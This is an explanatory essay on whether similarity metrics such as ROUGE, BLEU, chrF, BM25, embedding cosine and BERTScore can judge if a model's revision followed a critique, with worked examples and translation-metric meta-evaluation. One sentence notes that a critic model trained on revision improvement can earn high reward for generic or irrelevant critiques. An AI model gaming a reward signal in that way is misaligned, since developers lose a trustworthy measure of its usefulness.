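# Can automatic similarity scores tell whether a revision followed a critique?

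## Critiques, revisions and the idea of comparing them

A language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, and developers can improve it by training it on better versions of its own writing. Some training methods use critiques to get those versions. A critique is written feedback on a text that states or implies a change to make, and a revision is the new version a model writes after receiving the critique. Research papers often call these "feedback" and "refinements". Models do not always make the suggested change, so these methods need a way to choose which revisions to train on. One way that takes little computation is to score how similar each revision is to the critique and keep the one with the highest score.

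The rule assumes that a revision resembling the critique has followed it. Following a critique means making the requested changes because of the critique. This is different from improving the text, since a model can improve a summary while ignoring the critique, or make it worse by following a bad one.

### From critique to training data

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, used the procedure to teach a model to summarise Reddit posts. InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, wrote a short summary of a post. A person read both and wrote a critique. The model then received the post, its summary and the critique, and was told twenty times to write an improved summary that took the critique into account. Language models pick their words partly at random, so one attempt might address every point of the critique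 and another none. The researchers kept one of the twenty revisions. After doing this for 100 posts, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on the results, meaning they continued its training on a small set of chosen examples.

Each of those examples pairs a post with the revision that the researchers kept and leaves out the critique. The model therefore learns to write, from the post alone, the kind of summary that previously took a critique and a second attempt. A year later, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) repeated the procedure over several rounds in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. After each round, the fine-tuned model writes new texts for people to criticise in the next.

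The scheme is still in use, with variations. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to reproduce its own post-critique answer when it sees only the original prompt, because developers have plenty of critiques during training but users want a good answer on the first try. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of methods in which a model learns from its own improved outputs, lists human critique, compiler errors and failed software tests as material for this kind of training. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) use a second model as the critic instead of a person, and train it alongside the one that writes.

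### Why a program does the choosing

Two patient people could have read all 2,000 revisions in the 2022 study. The 2023 study had 5,000 training posts with five revisions each, or 25,000 revisions, and its annotators' working times show why nobody would want to choose among them by hand. On average they needed 61.5 seconds to decide which of two summaries was better, 182.5 seconds to write a critique and 195.5 seconds to write an ideal summary themselves. A critique thus saves 13 seconds over simply writing the target text. If a person then spends longer than that picking the best revision, the detour through critiques costs more human time than it saves. Finding the best of five by comparing them in pairs takes at least four comparisons, or about four minutes at the measured speed. (Someone who has already read the post would probably go faster after the first pair, though hardly fast enough.)

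Timing matters as well as cost, because the revisions have to be scored while the training runs. In the method that Kim and colleagues use, the critic model writes four critiques of each draft, the writing model revises the draft once for each critique, and the four scores determine how the critic changes. With 6,000 training prompts, that makes 24,000 revisions to score.

A program therefore has to choose among the candidates. Most older programs for scoring text compare a candidate with a reference, a human-written example of the desired output. The method was meant to avoid writing references, so the program has only the post, the first draft, the critique and the candidates. When people write the critiques, the critique is the only one of these texts in which someone has described what this particular summary should be like.

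### The case for similarity to the critique

In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues used similarity because, they wrote, "feedback often describes what the ideal or improved text would look like". If that is right, the critique can stand in for the missing reference text. They converted the critique and each of the twenty revisions into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent a text, with related texts lying close together. Then they kept the revision whose embedding was closest in direction to the critique's.

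Comparing revisions with the critique could work even though a critique and a summary are different kinds of writing, because the program only has to rank the candidates against each other. All twenty revise the same summary of the same post, so they share most of their content, and any difference in their scores must come from the parts that differ. If the critique lists facts that the summary lacks, a revision that includes more of those facts should score as more similar to the critique.

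One critique from the 2022 study shows how well the idea can work. The model had summarised a woman's post as a question about whether to ask her "committed" boyfriend if he had lied about visiting an old flame. The critic wanted the summary to add that the suspected visit came early in the relationship, that he had already denied it when the two were drunk, and that he had lied before. The revision with the highest similarity to the critique includes all of this. The critic also wanted the word "committed" removed, since the post does not stress it. The selected revision omits the word, but similarity is unlikely to be the reason, because keeping it would have given the revision one more word in common with the critique.

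A smaller example separates the two kinds of request. Suppose that a model reads a long story and summarises it like this:

> He was fired, quarrelled with his sister and moved home.

In the story the man resigned, and his sister later apologised. One reader writes the critique "Mention that his sister apologised". A good revision would be "He was fired, quarrelled with his sister, who apologised, and moved home", which repeats the critique's key words. Another reader writes "Remove the claim that he was fired". A good revision would then be "He quarrelled with his sister and moved home", which shares only the word "he" with the critique, whereas the unrevised summary contains the whole phrase "he was fired".

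The rationale is plausible when a critique names missing content in roughly the words that the revised text will use. How often that happens depends on who writes the critiques and under what instructions. Two of the researchers wrote the 2022 critiques, following guidelines that told them to say how to improve the summary, which encourages a critic to describe the desired text. For the 2023 study, Scheurer and colleagues had annotators sort their critiques by type. Of these, 77% concerned coverage, meaning how well the summary conveys the important information in the post, 16% accuracy and 5% coherence. Similarity seems well suited to coverage critiques that name the missing content, but a critic can also write "this leaves out the most important part" without naming the part. Critiques of accuracy tend to repeat the error, and critiques of coherence, such as "hard to follow", describe the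 writing more than its subject. The 2023 paper calls similarity the less general approach because it assumes that good revisions are close in meaning to the critique.

The comparison is also limited because it uses only the critique and the revision. It leaves out the first draft, so the score measures how closely those two texts resemble each other and contains no direct information about what the model changed.

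### Four meanings of "followed"

Someone who asks whether a revision followed a critique may want to know whether each requested change is present, whether the model made it because of the critique, whether anything else broke along the way, or whether the text is better overall. These come apart even in a one-sentence summary. Take the critique "Mention that his sister apologised" and three possible revisions:

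| Revision | Requested change present? | Made because of the critique? | Anything else broken? | Better overall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He was fired, quarrelled with his sister, who apologised, and moved home. | Yes | The text alone cannot settle it | No | Yes |
| His sister apologised and he moved home. | Yes | The text alone cannot settle it | Yes: the job and the quarrel are gone | Probably not |
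| He resigned, quarrelled with his sister and moved home. | No | No | No | Yes: it corrects an error |

A single score has to rank these three sentences, and the right ranking depends on what the score is meant to measure. The sentence that leaves out the quarrel ties for first place if the score measures whether the requested change is present, but it ranks below the sentence that ignored the critique if the score measures overall quality.

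Checking whether a revision contains the requested changes requires splitting the critique into parts. *Edit Recommendation* (2026), a study of the changes that users request in a chatbot's answers, splits every request into requirements, each with a target and a change. "Make it shorter" is one requirement, and a request for Australian addresses, no numbering and 100 entries is three. Counted this way, the critique about the boyfriend has at least four requirements, one deletion and three additions, and a revision may satisfy any number of them. The splitting rules also cover critiques that only imply a change. For example, a report that some code throws an error counts as a request to fix the error, but it leaves the choice of fix open, so there is no particular wording to look for in the revision.

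It is harder to tell whether the critique caused a change, because the model might have made the same change without it. A model that reread the story might notice the apology on its own, for example. Similarly, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) hired annotators for *HelpSteer3* to edit chatbot responses according to other people's feedback, but many of the early edits reflected what the editor personally thought the response needed instead.

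Researchers test whether a critique caused a revision's improvement by removing the critique or replacing it. Kim and colleagues have the same model revise the same draft with the critique written for it, with no critique, with a stock critique that would suit any text, and with a critique written for another draft. If the revisions improve just as much without the matching critique, its content did not cause the improvement. In *Revision or Re-Solving?*, Ning, Li and Yu (2026) apply the same logic to pipelines in which one model reviews another model's draft. They show the reviewer the real draft, an empty placeholder in the same format, or only the original question, to separate what the draft contributed from what the reviewer could have done alone. *RefineBench* (2025), a test of how well models revise, has a setting that tells the model about only some of the checklist items it failed.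 If the model then fixes one of the other items, feedback on that item cannot be the reason. These designs all compare many texts, so the cause of any single revision may remain unknown.

Whether a revision followed the critique matters a great deal when someone uses the revision to judge the critique, though perhaps not much when the only goal is to collect good training examples. Kim and colleagues train a critic model by rewarding it for useful critiques, and they note that a generic or irrelevant critique can earn a high reward whenever the revision improves for unrelated reasons.

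Readers checking whether a revision made the requested change can easily miss damage elsewhere in the text. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave models student essays on self-driving cars together with an expert's feedback, and in one condition asked for grammar corrections only. One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready for such cars "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". The model changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is grammatical but reverses the comparison. A milder form of the problem occurs in programming. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) describes repairs to nearly correct code that pass their tests but also wrap a function in defensive checks or change the form of its output, leaving reviewers with more to read.

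Most developers ultimately want overall quality, and descriptions of the pipeline easily confuse this with whether a revision followed the critique. Scheurer and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their method selects the revision "incorporating the most feedback". Song and colleagues, summarising the same method three years later, described a different filter, in which the method trains on a revision if it is a better response than the first attempt. Kim and colleagues select training examples for the writing model by quality alone, because the language model that compares each revision with its draft is not given the critique.

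The two filters differ most when the critic is wrong. Suppose the man in the story really was fired. A model that receives the critique "Remove the claim that he was fired" deletes the claim because of the critique and changes nothing else. It has made the requested change, but the summary is now missing a true and important fact.

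## How similarity scores are computed

A program can measure how similar two texts are by comparing their embeddings or by using a lexical metric, which counts the words or characters they share. Most lexical metrics come from machine translation and summarisation. Their designers meant them to compare two texts of the same kind, such as two summaries of one article, but the formulas still produce a score when a critique replaces the reference text.

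### Counting shared words

The simplest lexical metric counts single words. Precision is the fraction of the revision's words that also occur in the critique, and recall is the fraction of the critique's words that also occur in the revision. F1 combines them:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × shared words / (words in the revision + words in the critique)

For example, the critique "Mention that his sister apologised" has five words, and the revision "He was fired and moved home after his sister apologised" has ten. They share "his", "sister" and "apologised", so precision is 3/10, recall is 3/5 and F1 is 6/15, or 0.40. The unrevised summary, "He was fired, quarrelled with his sister and moved home", also has ten words but shares only "his" and "sister" with the critique, so its F1 is 4/15, or 0.27. The revision correctly scores higher, but only because it contains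 the word "apologised".

This count is called ROUGE-1, after a package for scoring summaries. According to Lin's *ROUGE*, the package was built because even a simple manual evaluation of the summaries at one research competition would have taken over 3,000 hours. Lin defined ROUGE-1 as recall, but software now commonly reports F1 as well.

ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so the package also includes scores that partly account for it. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and uses its length as the number of shared words. Lin compared "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" with the reference "police killed the gunman". Both share one word pair with it ("the gunman"), so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score. ROUGE-L gives 0.75 to the sentence with the right meaning and 0.50 to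 the reversed one.

Here are the F1 versions of all three scores for six summaries, each compared with the critique about the sister's apology:

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrevised: He was fired, quarrelled with his sister and moved home. | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Apology added, quarrel lost: He was fired and moved home after his sister apologised. | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
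| Apology added, nothing lost: He was fired, quarrelled with his sister, who apologised, and moved home. | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Apology added, job and quarrel lost: His sister apologised and he moved home. | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Wrong person apologises: He was fired, apologised to his sister and moved home. | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Apology denied: He was fired and moved home, though his sister never apologised. | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

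All three scores rank the shortest summary first, even though it has lost most of the story. When several revisions share the same number of words with the critique, F1 is highest for the one with the fewest other words. Using recall alone would remove this bias, but then making a revision longer could only help its score. ROUGE-2 ranks the most complete revision below the unrevised text because "who" separates "sister" from "apologised". ROUGE-L penalises the summary in which the wrong person apologises. All three scores are too high for the denial. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L rate it well above the unrevised text, and ROUGE-2 rates it slightly above the best revision.

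BLEU, the most widely used metric in machine translation, works from precision. It computes the precision of single words and of sequences of two, three and four words (p₁ to p₄), and multiplies their geometric mean by a penalty for candidates shorter than the reference:

> BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

In translation, BLEU is usually computed over a whole collection of sentences at once. It tends to fail on a single short critique. None of the six summaries shares a four-word sequence with the critique, so p₄ is zero and all six score zero. Smoothed versions avoid the zeros. BLEU also captures word order only within short sequences. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *BERTScore* that changing "A because B" to "B because A" lowers the score only slightly when A and B are long phrases, since most of the short sequences stay the same.

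Another metric, chrF, replaces words with sequences of characters, typically one to six characters long, and combines their precision (P) and recall (R):

> chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

Developers often set chrF's β to 2, which gives recall more weight than precision. A revision that mentions "his sister's apology" gets some credit for "apologised", because both words contain "apolog". But chrF also gives credit for matches between unrelated words, such as "resigned" and "designed", which share seven letters in a row. It is no better than ROUGE at detecting who apologised, or whether anyone did.

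### Giving rare words more weight

All these metrics treat "that" and "apologised" as equally important. BM25, a formula that search engines use to rank documents for a query, gives more weight to rare words. With the critique as the query and each revision as a document, a revision's score is a sum over the critique's words:

> score = sum of weight × f / (f + k × L)

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the revision. L equals 1 for a revision of average length and grows with length, so each match adds less to the score in a longer revision. The constant k, usually between 1.2 and 2, limits how much repeating a word can raise the score. When k is 1.2 and the revision is of average length, a word that occurs once contributes 45% of its weight, and one that occurs three times contributes 71%.

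The weight depends on how many texts in some collection contain the word. In a common version, for a collection of N texts of which n contain the word, it is

> weight = log(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

If 800 of 1,000 Reddit posts contain "that" and 10 contain "apologised", the weights are 0.22 and 4.56, so a match on "apologised" counts about twenty times as much. A developer could also use the twenty candidate revisions as the collection. If all twenty contain "sister" and five contain "apologised", the weights are 0.02 and 1.34. The score then depends mostly on words that distinguish the candidates, as it should when a program is choosing among them.

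BM25 still uses only word counts and ignores word order. The word "never" does not occur in the critique, so adding it to a revision lowers the revision's score only by making the text slightly longer.

### One embedding for a whole text

Word counts also fail when the revision uses different words. A summary saying that the man's sister "said she was sorry" gets no credit for "apologised" under ROUGE, and this is the sort of gap that embeddings should close. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

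> cosine = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

A program computes u · v by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. |u| is the length of u when drawn as an arrow. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling every number in one list doesn't change the cosine, because it depends only on the directions of the arrows.

The 2022 experiment by Scheurer and colleagues used embeddings from OpenAI. *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how these were made. A network processes the text up to an end marker, and its internal state at that marker becomes the embedding, a list of 1,024 to 12,288 numbers depending on the size of the model. Because the network processes each text separately, it compresses a revision without access to the critique, and a detail that matters to the critic may barely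 change the embedding.

What counts as close depends on the training. Neelakantan and colleagues collected pairs of neighbouring passages from the internet and processed thousands of pairs at a time. For each passage, training raised the cosine with its true neighbour and lowered the cosine with the neighbours of all the other passages in the batch. This is contrastive training. For a passage x with neighbour y, the training minimises

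> loss = −log( e^(t × cosine(x, y)) / sum of e^(t × cosine(x, y′)) over every y′ in the batch )

where t is a scaling factor that the training also adjusts. The loss is small when the true neighbour stands out from the rest. *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training* (2022) uses a loss of the same form, and that paper describes the aim as distinguishing relevant pairs from irrelevant ones.

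Most other passages in a batch are about different subjects, so the network can usually pick out the neighbour by subject alone. The training therefore does little to teach the network to separate "his sister apologised" from "his sister never apologised", since either sentence could appear next to the same paragraph about a family quarrel. This kind of relatedness is useful for search, but a critique is related to every revision of the summary it discusses, including those that ignore it. Whether a revision followed the critique depends on whether it makes the change the critique requests, and nothing in these training pairs represents a request and its fulfilment.

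Neelakantan and colleagues' models beat earlier ones on search and classification but did worse on standard tests of sentence similarity. The largest averaged 71.1 across five tests, against 79.8 for an earlier model. They suggested that the tests might use a different definition of similarity, and illustrated how vague the term is by asking whether "Jack loves Jill" and "Mary loves chocolates" are similar. When they trained the model further on sentence pairs where one follows from the other, with contradictory pairs as negative examples, the average rose to 80.3. A developer could in principle train a model on critiques in a similar way. Scheurer and colleagues mentioned earlier work on embeddings of critiques as a possible way to improve their selection step.

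Later models still handle negation poorly, according to *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025). Its standard example is that text encoders give high cosines to pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school". The remedy it explores is again further training, this time on examples written by a language model. Handling specialised vocabulary well does not solve the problem. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) chose an embedding model for its handling of medical terms, but still warned that "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" may score as highly similar.

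This problem is worse in longer text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence saying that additional grant funding "may be available" with a version saying it "may very well be available", and the two have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating the original sentence gives 0.98, so reversing the meaning lowers the score less than adding emphasis does. Critiques often ask for this kind of small but important change within a longer text.

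The embedding may still contain the missing information. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied models that match texts with images and found that putting "not" before a concept moved the text's embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. The similarity score failed because it did not make proper use of that shift. If the same holds for embeddings of critiques and revisions, a better way of reading them could recover some of what the cosine misses.

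### How training affects the cosine

Cosine values can also depend on technical choices unrelated to meaning. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved this in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* for a simple class of models used in recommender systems. Such a model gives each user and item a list of numbers, and predicts a user's interest in an item by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products.

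Rescaling a model's vectors can change which item is nearest to another without changing the model's predictions. Suppose item A is (1, 1), item B is (1, −1) and item C is (0, 1). The cosine of A with B is 0 and with C is 0.71, so C is closer to A. Multiplying the first number of every item by 3 and dividing the first number of every user by 3 leaves every prediction the same, because the two changes cancel out. But A is now (3, 1) and B is (3, −1). The cosine of A with B rises to 0.80 and with C falls to 0.32, so B is now closer to A.

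One common way of training these models allows such rescaling. Steck and colleagues show that one allowed rescaling even gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. Another common method fixes the scale, but it is unclear whether the scale it sets gives good similarities. They expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, but offer no proof.

The result does not transfer directly to the embeddings in the 2022 critique experiment, because Neelakantan and colleagues trained on the cosine itself. Steck and colleagues list this as a remedy. Rescaling one dimension would then generally change the training loss, so the cosine is not arbitrary in the sense of the proof. It still depends on the choice of training pairs, so two embedding models can give different revisions the highest similarity to a critique, and a cosine of 0.8 from one model may not mean the same as 0.8 from the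 other.

### Matching token by token

BERTScore keeps an embedding for every token (a word or piece of a word) instead of reducing the text to one. Zhang and colleagues took these embeddings from BERT, a language model released by Google in 2018, and related models. The same word gets a different embedding in different sentences, because the network takes the surrounding words into account. With the critique as the reference, the calculation is:

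> recall = average, over the critique's tokens, of the highest cosine with any token in the revision
>
> precision = average, over the revision's tokens, of the highest cosine with any token in the critique

F1 combines the two as before. Partial matches now count, so "sorry" can earn some credit for "apologised". Zhang and colleagues illustrate the gain with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" because it counts only identical words. BERTScore also did better than other metrics on sentence pairs designed to make paraphrase tests fail. Like BM25, it can give rare words more weight.

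The matching ignores position, and several tokens may match the same one. Word order and who did what affect the score only through the effect of context on each token's embedding. In the summary that denies the apology, "his", "sister" and "apologised" all still have close matches in the critique, and "never" lowers precision only a little. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that cosines between BERT embeddings understate the similarity of common words compared with human judgments, even between two uses of the same word. The paper traced this effect to how often words occur in BERT's training data.

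Raw BERTScores also look more impressive than they are, because they fall in a narrow part of the possible range. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored a million random sentence pairs for each language and model, used the average score, b, as a baseline, and rescaled each score to (score − b) / (1 − b). Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change how candidates rank.

### Which texts to compare

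Any of these formulas can compare different pairs of texts, and the choice of pair determines what the score can detect. Comparing the revision with the critique can detect whether content named in the critique appears in the revision. But the score also counts content that was already in the draft, which is why the unrevised summary scores 0.27. "He resigned, quarrelled with his sister and moved home" ignores the critique but scores 0.29 because it is one word shorter. Subtracting the draft's score shows whether a revision has moved closer to the critique, but it doesn't change which revision of that draft scores highest, because the same amount is subtracted from each.

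Comparing the revision with a reference text measures how close it is to one good answer. The comparison doesn't use the critique, so a revision can ignore the critique and still score well by resembling the reference. A good revision can also score badly because its wording differs. Developers still train models with such comparisons. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, reward a model that plays film characters partly by the BERTScore between its line and the line in their dataset.

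Comparing the revision with the original draft shows how much the model changed. This can catch an unedited copy or a wholesale rewrite, but it cannot distinguish a requested edit from an unwanted one. Some metrics, such as SARI and GLEU, take both the original and a reference into account (Jourdan, Boudin and colleagues, 2025, *Identifying Reliable Evaluation Metrics for Scientific Text Revision*).

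The remaining option is to compare only the change with the critique. For the revision that adds the apology and loses nothing, the added words are "who apologised". They share one word with the critique, for an F1 of 2/7, or 0.29. The unrevised summary has no added words and scores zero, as does the one that only changes "was fired" to "resigned". This method gives no credit for old content, and the list of removed words would show where other revisions dropped the quarrel. But the summary in which the man apologises to his sister also scores 0.29, because its added words are "apologised to", which don't show who apologised without the surrounding text.

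With embeddings, a program can subtract the draft's embedding from the revision's and compare the difference with the critique. This adds less than one might expect. If r, d and c are the embeddings of the revision, draft and critique, then

> (r − d) · c = r · c − d · c

The last term is the same for every revision of one draft, so subtracting it cannot change their order. Dividing by the length of r − d, as the cosine does, can change the order, because it favours a small move in the critique's direction over a large one that also goes in other directions. This would help penalise unrequested edits, provided that carrying out a critique moves a text's embedding towards the critique's. Carrying out a request to delete something may well move the embedding away from the critique's.

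## How well the scores agree with human judges when a reference text exists

Most of the evidence about similarity scores comes from translation and summarisation, where researchers compare a model's output with a reference text. To test a metric, they ask people to rate a set of outputs, score the same outputs with the metric and calculate how well the two sets of numbers agree. The result of this test, called meta-evaluation, depends heavily on which outputs the researchers compare. A metric can work well for telling a strong system from a weak one but be nearly useless for ranking several outputs for the same input, which is what choosing among revisions of one summary requires.

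### Systems, pooled outputs and single items

Much of this work takes place at WMT, an annual conference on machine translation that runs competitions for translation systems and for the metrics that score them. Suppose that N systems each translate the same M segments (a segment is a sentence or short paragraph), and that people rate all N × M translations. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, describe several ways to compare the ratings with a metric's scores, including these:

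> system-level agreement = correlation between the systems' N average ratings and their N average metric scores
>
> pooled agreement = correlation over all N × M translations at once
>
> within-item agreement = average, over the M segments, of the correlation among the N translations of each segment

The correlation is often Pearson's r. It is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one and 0 when there is no linear relationship.

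Metrics agree with human judges most easily on whole systems, because averaging over many segments removes much of a metric's random error. If the errors on different segments are independent, averaging over 400 segments makes the error twenty times smaller. Wei (2019) notes in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* that for translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was above 0.9 for systems but below 0.5 for single segments.

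Some errors on single segments are large. In one of Wei's examples, people rated the translation "if the two factories closed, the power market demand will be greatly reduced" among the best third, but its BLEU score was 0.07 because the reference made the same point in other words. Another translation, which left a man's name in Chinese characters and added "wrote", was rated among the worst third but scored 0.71 because the rest matched the reference. Such errors can cancel out over thousands of segments. But a program that chooses among twenty revisions of one summary scores each revision only once, so a single large error may determine which one it keeps.

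Pooled agreement can mislead for another reason, which this invented example illustrates. People rate four revisions of each of three posts from 0 to 100, and a metric scores the same revisions. Each cell gives the human rating, then the metric's score.

| | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 | Correlation within the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10 / 0.22 | 20 / 0.24 | 30 / 0.21 | 40 / 0.23 | 0 |
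| Post B | 40 / 0.43 | 50 / 0.41 | 60 / 0.44 | 70 / 0.42 | 0 |
| Post C | 70 / 0.62 | 80 / 0.64 | 90 / 0.61 | 100 / 0.63 | 0 |

The high correlation over all twelve revisions, 0.91, reflects only which posts are easy to summarise. Within each post, the metric's scores have no linear relationship to the ratings. Keeping the highest-scoring revision of each post would give ratings of 20, 60 and 80, an average of 53. Picking at random would average 55, and the best possible choice would average 70.

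### When all the candidates are good

One model's revisions of a single summary are probably also closer in quality than outputs from many systems. This narrow spread, which statisticians call restriction of range, makes agreement with human judges harder to achieve because a metric's random error hides the small real differences.

*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) measured how well seven automatic metrics agreed with specialists' assessments of machine translations. Three commercial language models translated twenty passages by the ancient Greek physician Galen, ten from a general treatise called *On Mixtures* and ten from a book of drug recipes. Specialists marked the errors in all 60 translations, and the researchers converted these into scores out of 100. Four of the metrics are shown here (chrF++ is a version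 of chrF that also counts words).

| | *On Mixtures* | Drug recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert score | 95.2 | 79.9 |
| Standard deviation of expert scores | 4.8 | 26.2 |
| Correlation with BERTScore | −0.10 | 0.85 |
| Correlation with chrF++ | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with BLEU | −0.08 | 0.42 |
| Correlation with ROUGE-L | 0.13 | 0.24 |

BERTScore did very well on the drug recipes, where quality varied widely. On *On Mixtures*, where nearly all the translations were good, none of the seven metrics correlated significantly with the experts' judgments.

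The narrower range accounts for most of the drop in BERTScore's correlation. If its random error were the same size in both texts, reducing the standard deviation from 26.2 to 4.8 would cut the correlation from 0.85 to about 0.28. The measured correlation of −0.10 is lower than that, but with 30 translations the margin of error is nearly 0.4 in either direction.

The 0.85 correlation also overstates how well BERTScore agrees with human judges. Zainaldin and colleagues pooled the passages, so the figure partly reflects differences between passages. Much of it comes from two passages full of rare drug names, on which all three models failed badly. BERTScore's rank correlation, which extreme values affect less, was 0.71 on the drug recipes. The metric is still useful for finding very bad outputs, but these become rarer as a model improves, so it may help a training filter least when most revisions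 are already acceptable.

### Counting ties

A metric should not rank candidates that are equally good, and such ties are common. In the 2022 WMT data that Deutsch and colleagues analysed, human judges gave the same score to between 42% and 53% of the pairs of translations of one segment, depending on the language pair. In most of these ties, the judges had found no errors in either translation.

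The usual rank correlation, Kendall's tau, handles ties badly. It counts how often the metric and the human raters put pairs of outputs in the same order, but gives no credit when the metric correctly scores two outputs as equal. Some versions are also undefined when all the scores for a segment are equal, and WMT left such segments out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues showed that this exclusion could inflate a metric's correlation. When they rounded one metric's scores to a few whole numbers, all the scores in the hardest segments tied, so those segments were excluded and the correlation rose by a large margin.

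They proposed pairwise accuracy instead:

> accuracy = (pairs in the same order for the metric and the people + pairs tied for both) / all pairs

Suppose people score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so only the last pair is in the wrong order. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it wrongly separates all six pairs that people scored as equal. Of the 15 possible pairs, the first metric agrees with people on 14 (an accuracy of 0.93) and the second on 9 (0.60). The version of Kendall's tau that WMT used in 2021 and 2022 gives the two metrics 0.78 and 0.77, and the versions from several earlier years give the second metric a perfect 1.0.

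Metrics such as BERTScore give scores to many decimal places, so they almost never produce exact ties. Deutsch and colleagues therefore added tie calibration, which treats score differences below a cut-off as ties and chooses the cut-off that gives the highest accuracy. A similar step would make sense when scoring revisions against a critique. If a critique asks for a mention of the sister's apology and fifteen of twenty revisions include one, those fifteen are tied on whether they made the requested change, however their similarity scores rank them.

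### Metrics that get only part of the input

A metric can do well in a test for the wrong reasons. To detect this, researchers include sentinel metrics, which deliberately lack information needed for a proper judgment. One predicts a quality score from the source text alone, another from the reference alone, and a third from the translation alone. The third can detect clumsy language but can't check the meaning. If a sentinel ranks high, the test is measuring something other than how well metrics judge translations.

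*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) compared several tests on WMT's 2024 English–German data. The table also includes XCOMET, a neural metric trained on human judgments. The last column shows the paper's own measure, pairwise difference correlation. For every pair of translations of the same segment, it takes the difference in human rating and the difference in metric score, then correlates the two sets of differences across all segments.

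| Metric | Pooled r | Within-item r | Pairwise accuracy | Pairwise difference correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only sentinel | 0.262 | 0.000 | 0.429 | 0.000 |
| Reference-only sentinel | 0.246 | 0.000 | 0.429 | 0.000 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.306 | 0.298 | 0.517 | 0.223 |
| BLEU | 0.149 | 0.196 | 0.431 | 0.151 |
| chrF | 0.142 | 0.220 | 0.431 | 0.192 |
| BERTScore | 0.201 | 0.229 | 0.435 | 0.241 |
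| XCOMET | 0.459 | 0.404 | 0.530 | 0.443 |

In the pooled test, a metric that is not given the translation beats BLEU, chrF and BERTScore. It can do this because harder source texts tend to get worse translations, just as some posts in the invented example were easier to summarise. Within a segment, this sentinel metric has zero agreement with human judges because it gives every translation the same score.

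A metric that calls every pair a tie has a pairwise accuracy of 0.429 here, because human judges also saw a tie in 42.9% of the pairs. BLEU and chrF do barely better, at 0.431. An accuracy of 0.43 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many pairs were tied.

The translation-only sentinel is more worrying because it beats BERTScore in every column but the last without access to the source or the reference. Fluency alone apparently predicted the human ratings better than overlap with a correct translation did. DiIanni and Deutsch attribute this partly to a flaw in the tests, since accuracy counts many small style errors as heavily as a few serious errors.

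On the 2023 English–German data, pairwise accuracy ranked two further rounds of human annotation 5th and 8th, behind several automatic metrics, while pairwise difference correlation ranked them 1st and 2nd. If people are better judges than metrics, there is some reason to doubt the pairwise accuracy rankings.

### What the translation competitions found

By 2022 the organisers of WMT's metrics competition thought that word overlap had had its day, and they put "Stop Using BLEU" in the title of their report. The case against BLEU and its relatives rested on several years of results. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, still described chrF++ as a metric that, like BLEU, had repeatedly correlated poorly with human judgments. (They used it anyway, and on its own, for Bhojpuri and Maasai, because nobody had established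 whether the newer metrics work in those languages.)

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared metrics on 14 language pairs with references. The segment-level figures are pairwise accuracies with tie calibration. The system-level measure also compares pairs, but accounts for how certain each difference is.

| Metric | How it works | Segment level | System level |
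|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Matches token embeddings, with more weight on rare words | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| chrF | Counts shared character sequences | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| BERTScore | Matches token embeddings | 0.553 | 0.770 |
| BLEU | Counts shared word sequences | 0.543 | 0.770 |
| COMET-22 | Neural network trained on human ratings | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| Translation-only sentinel | Receives no source or reference | 0.494 | 0.572 |
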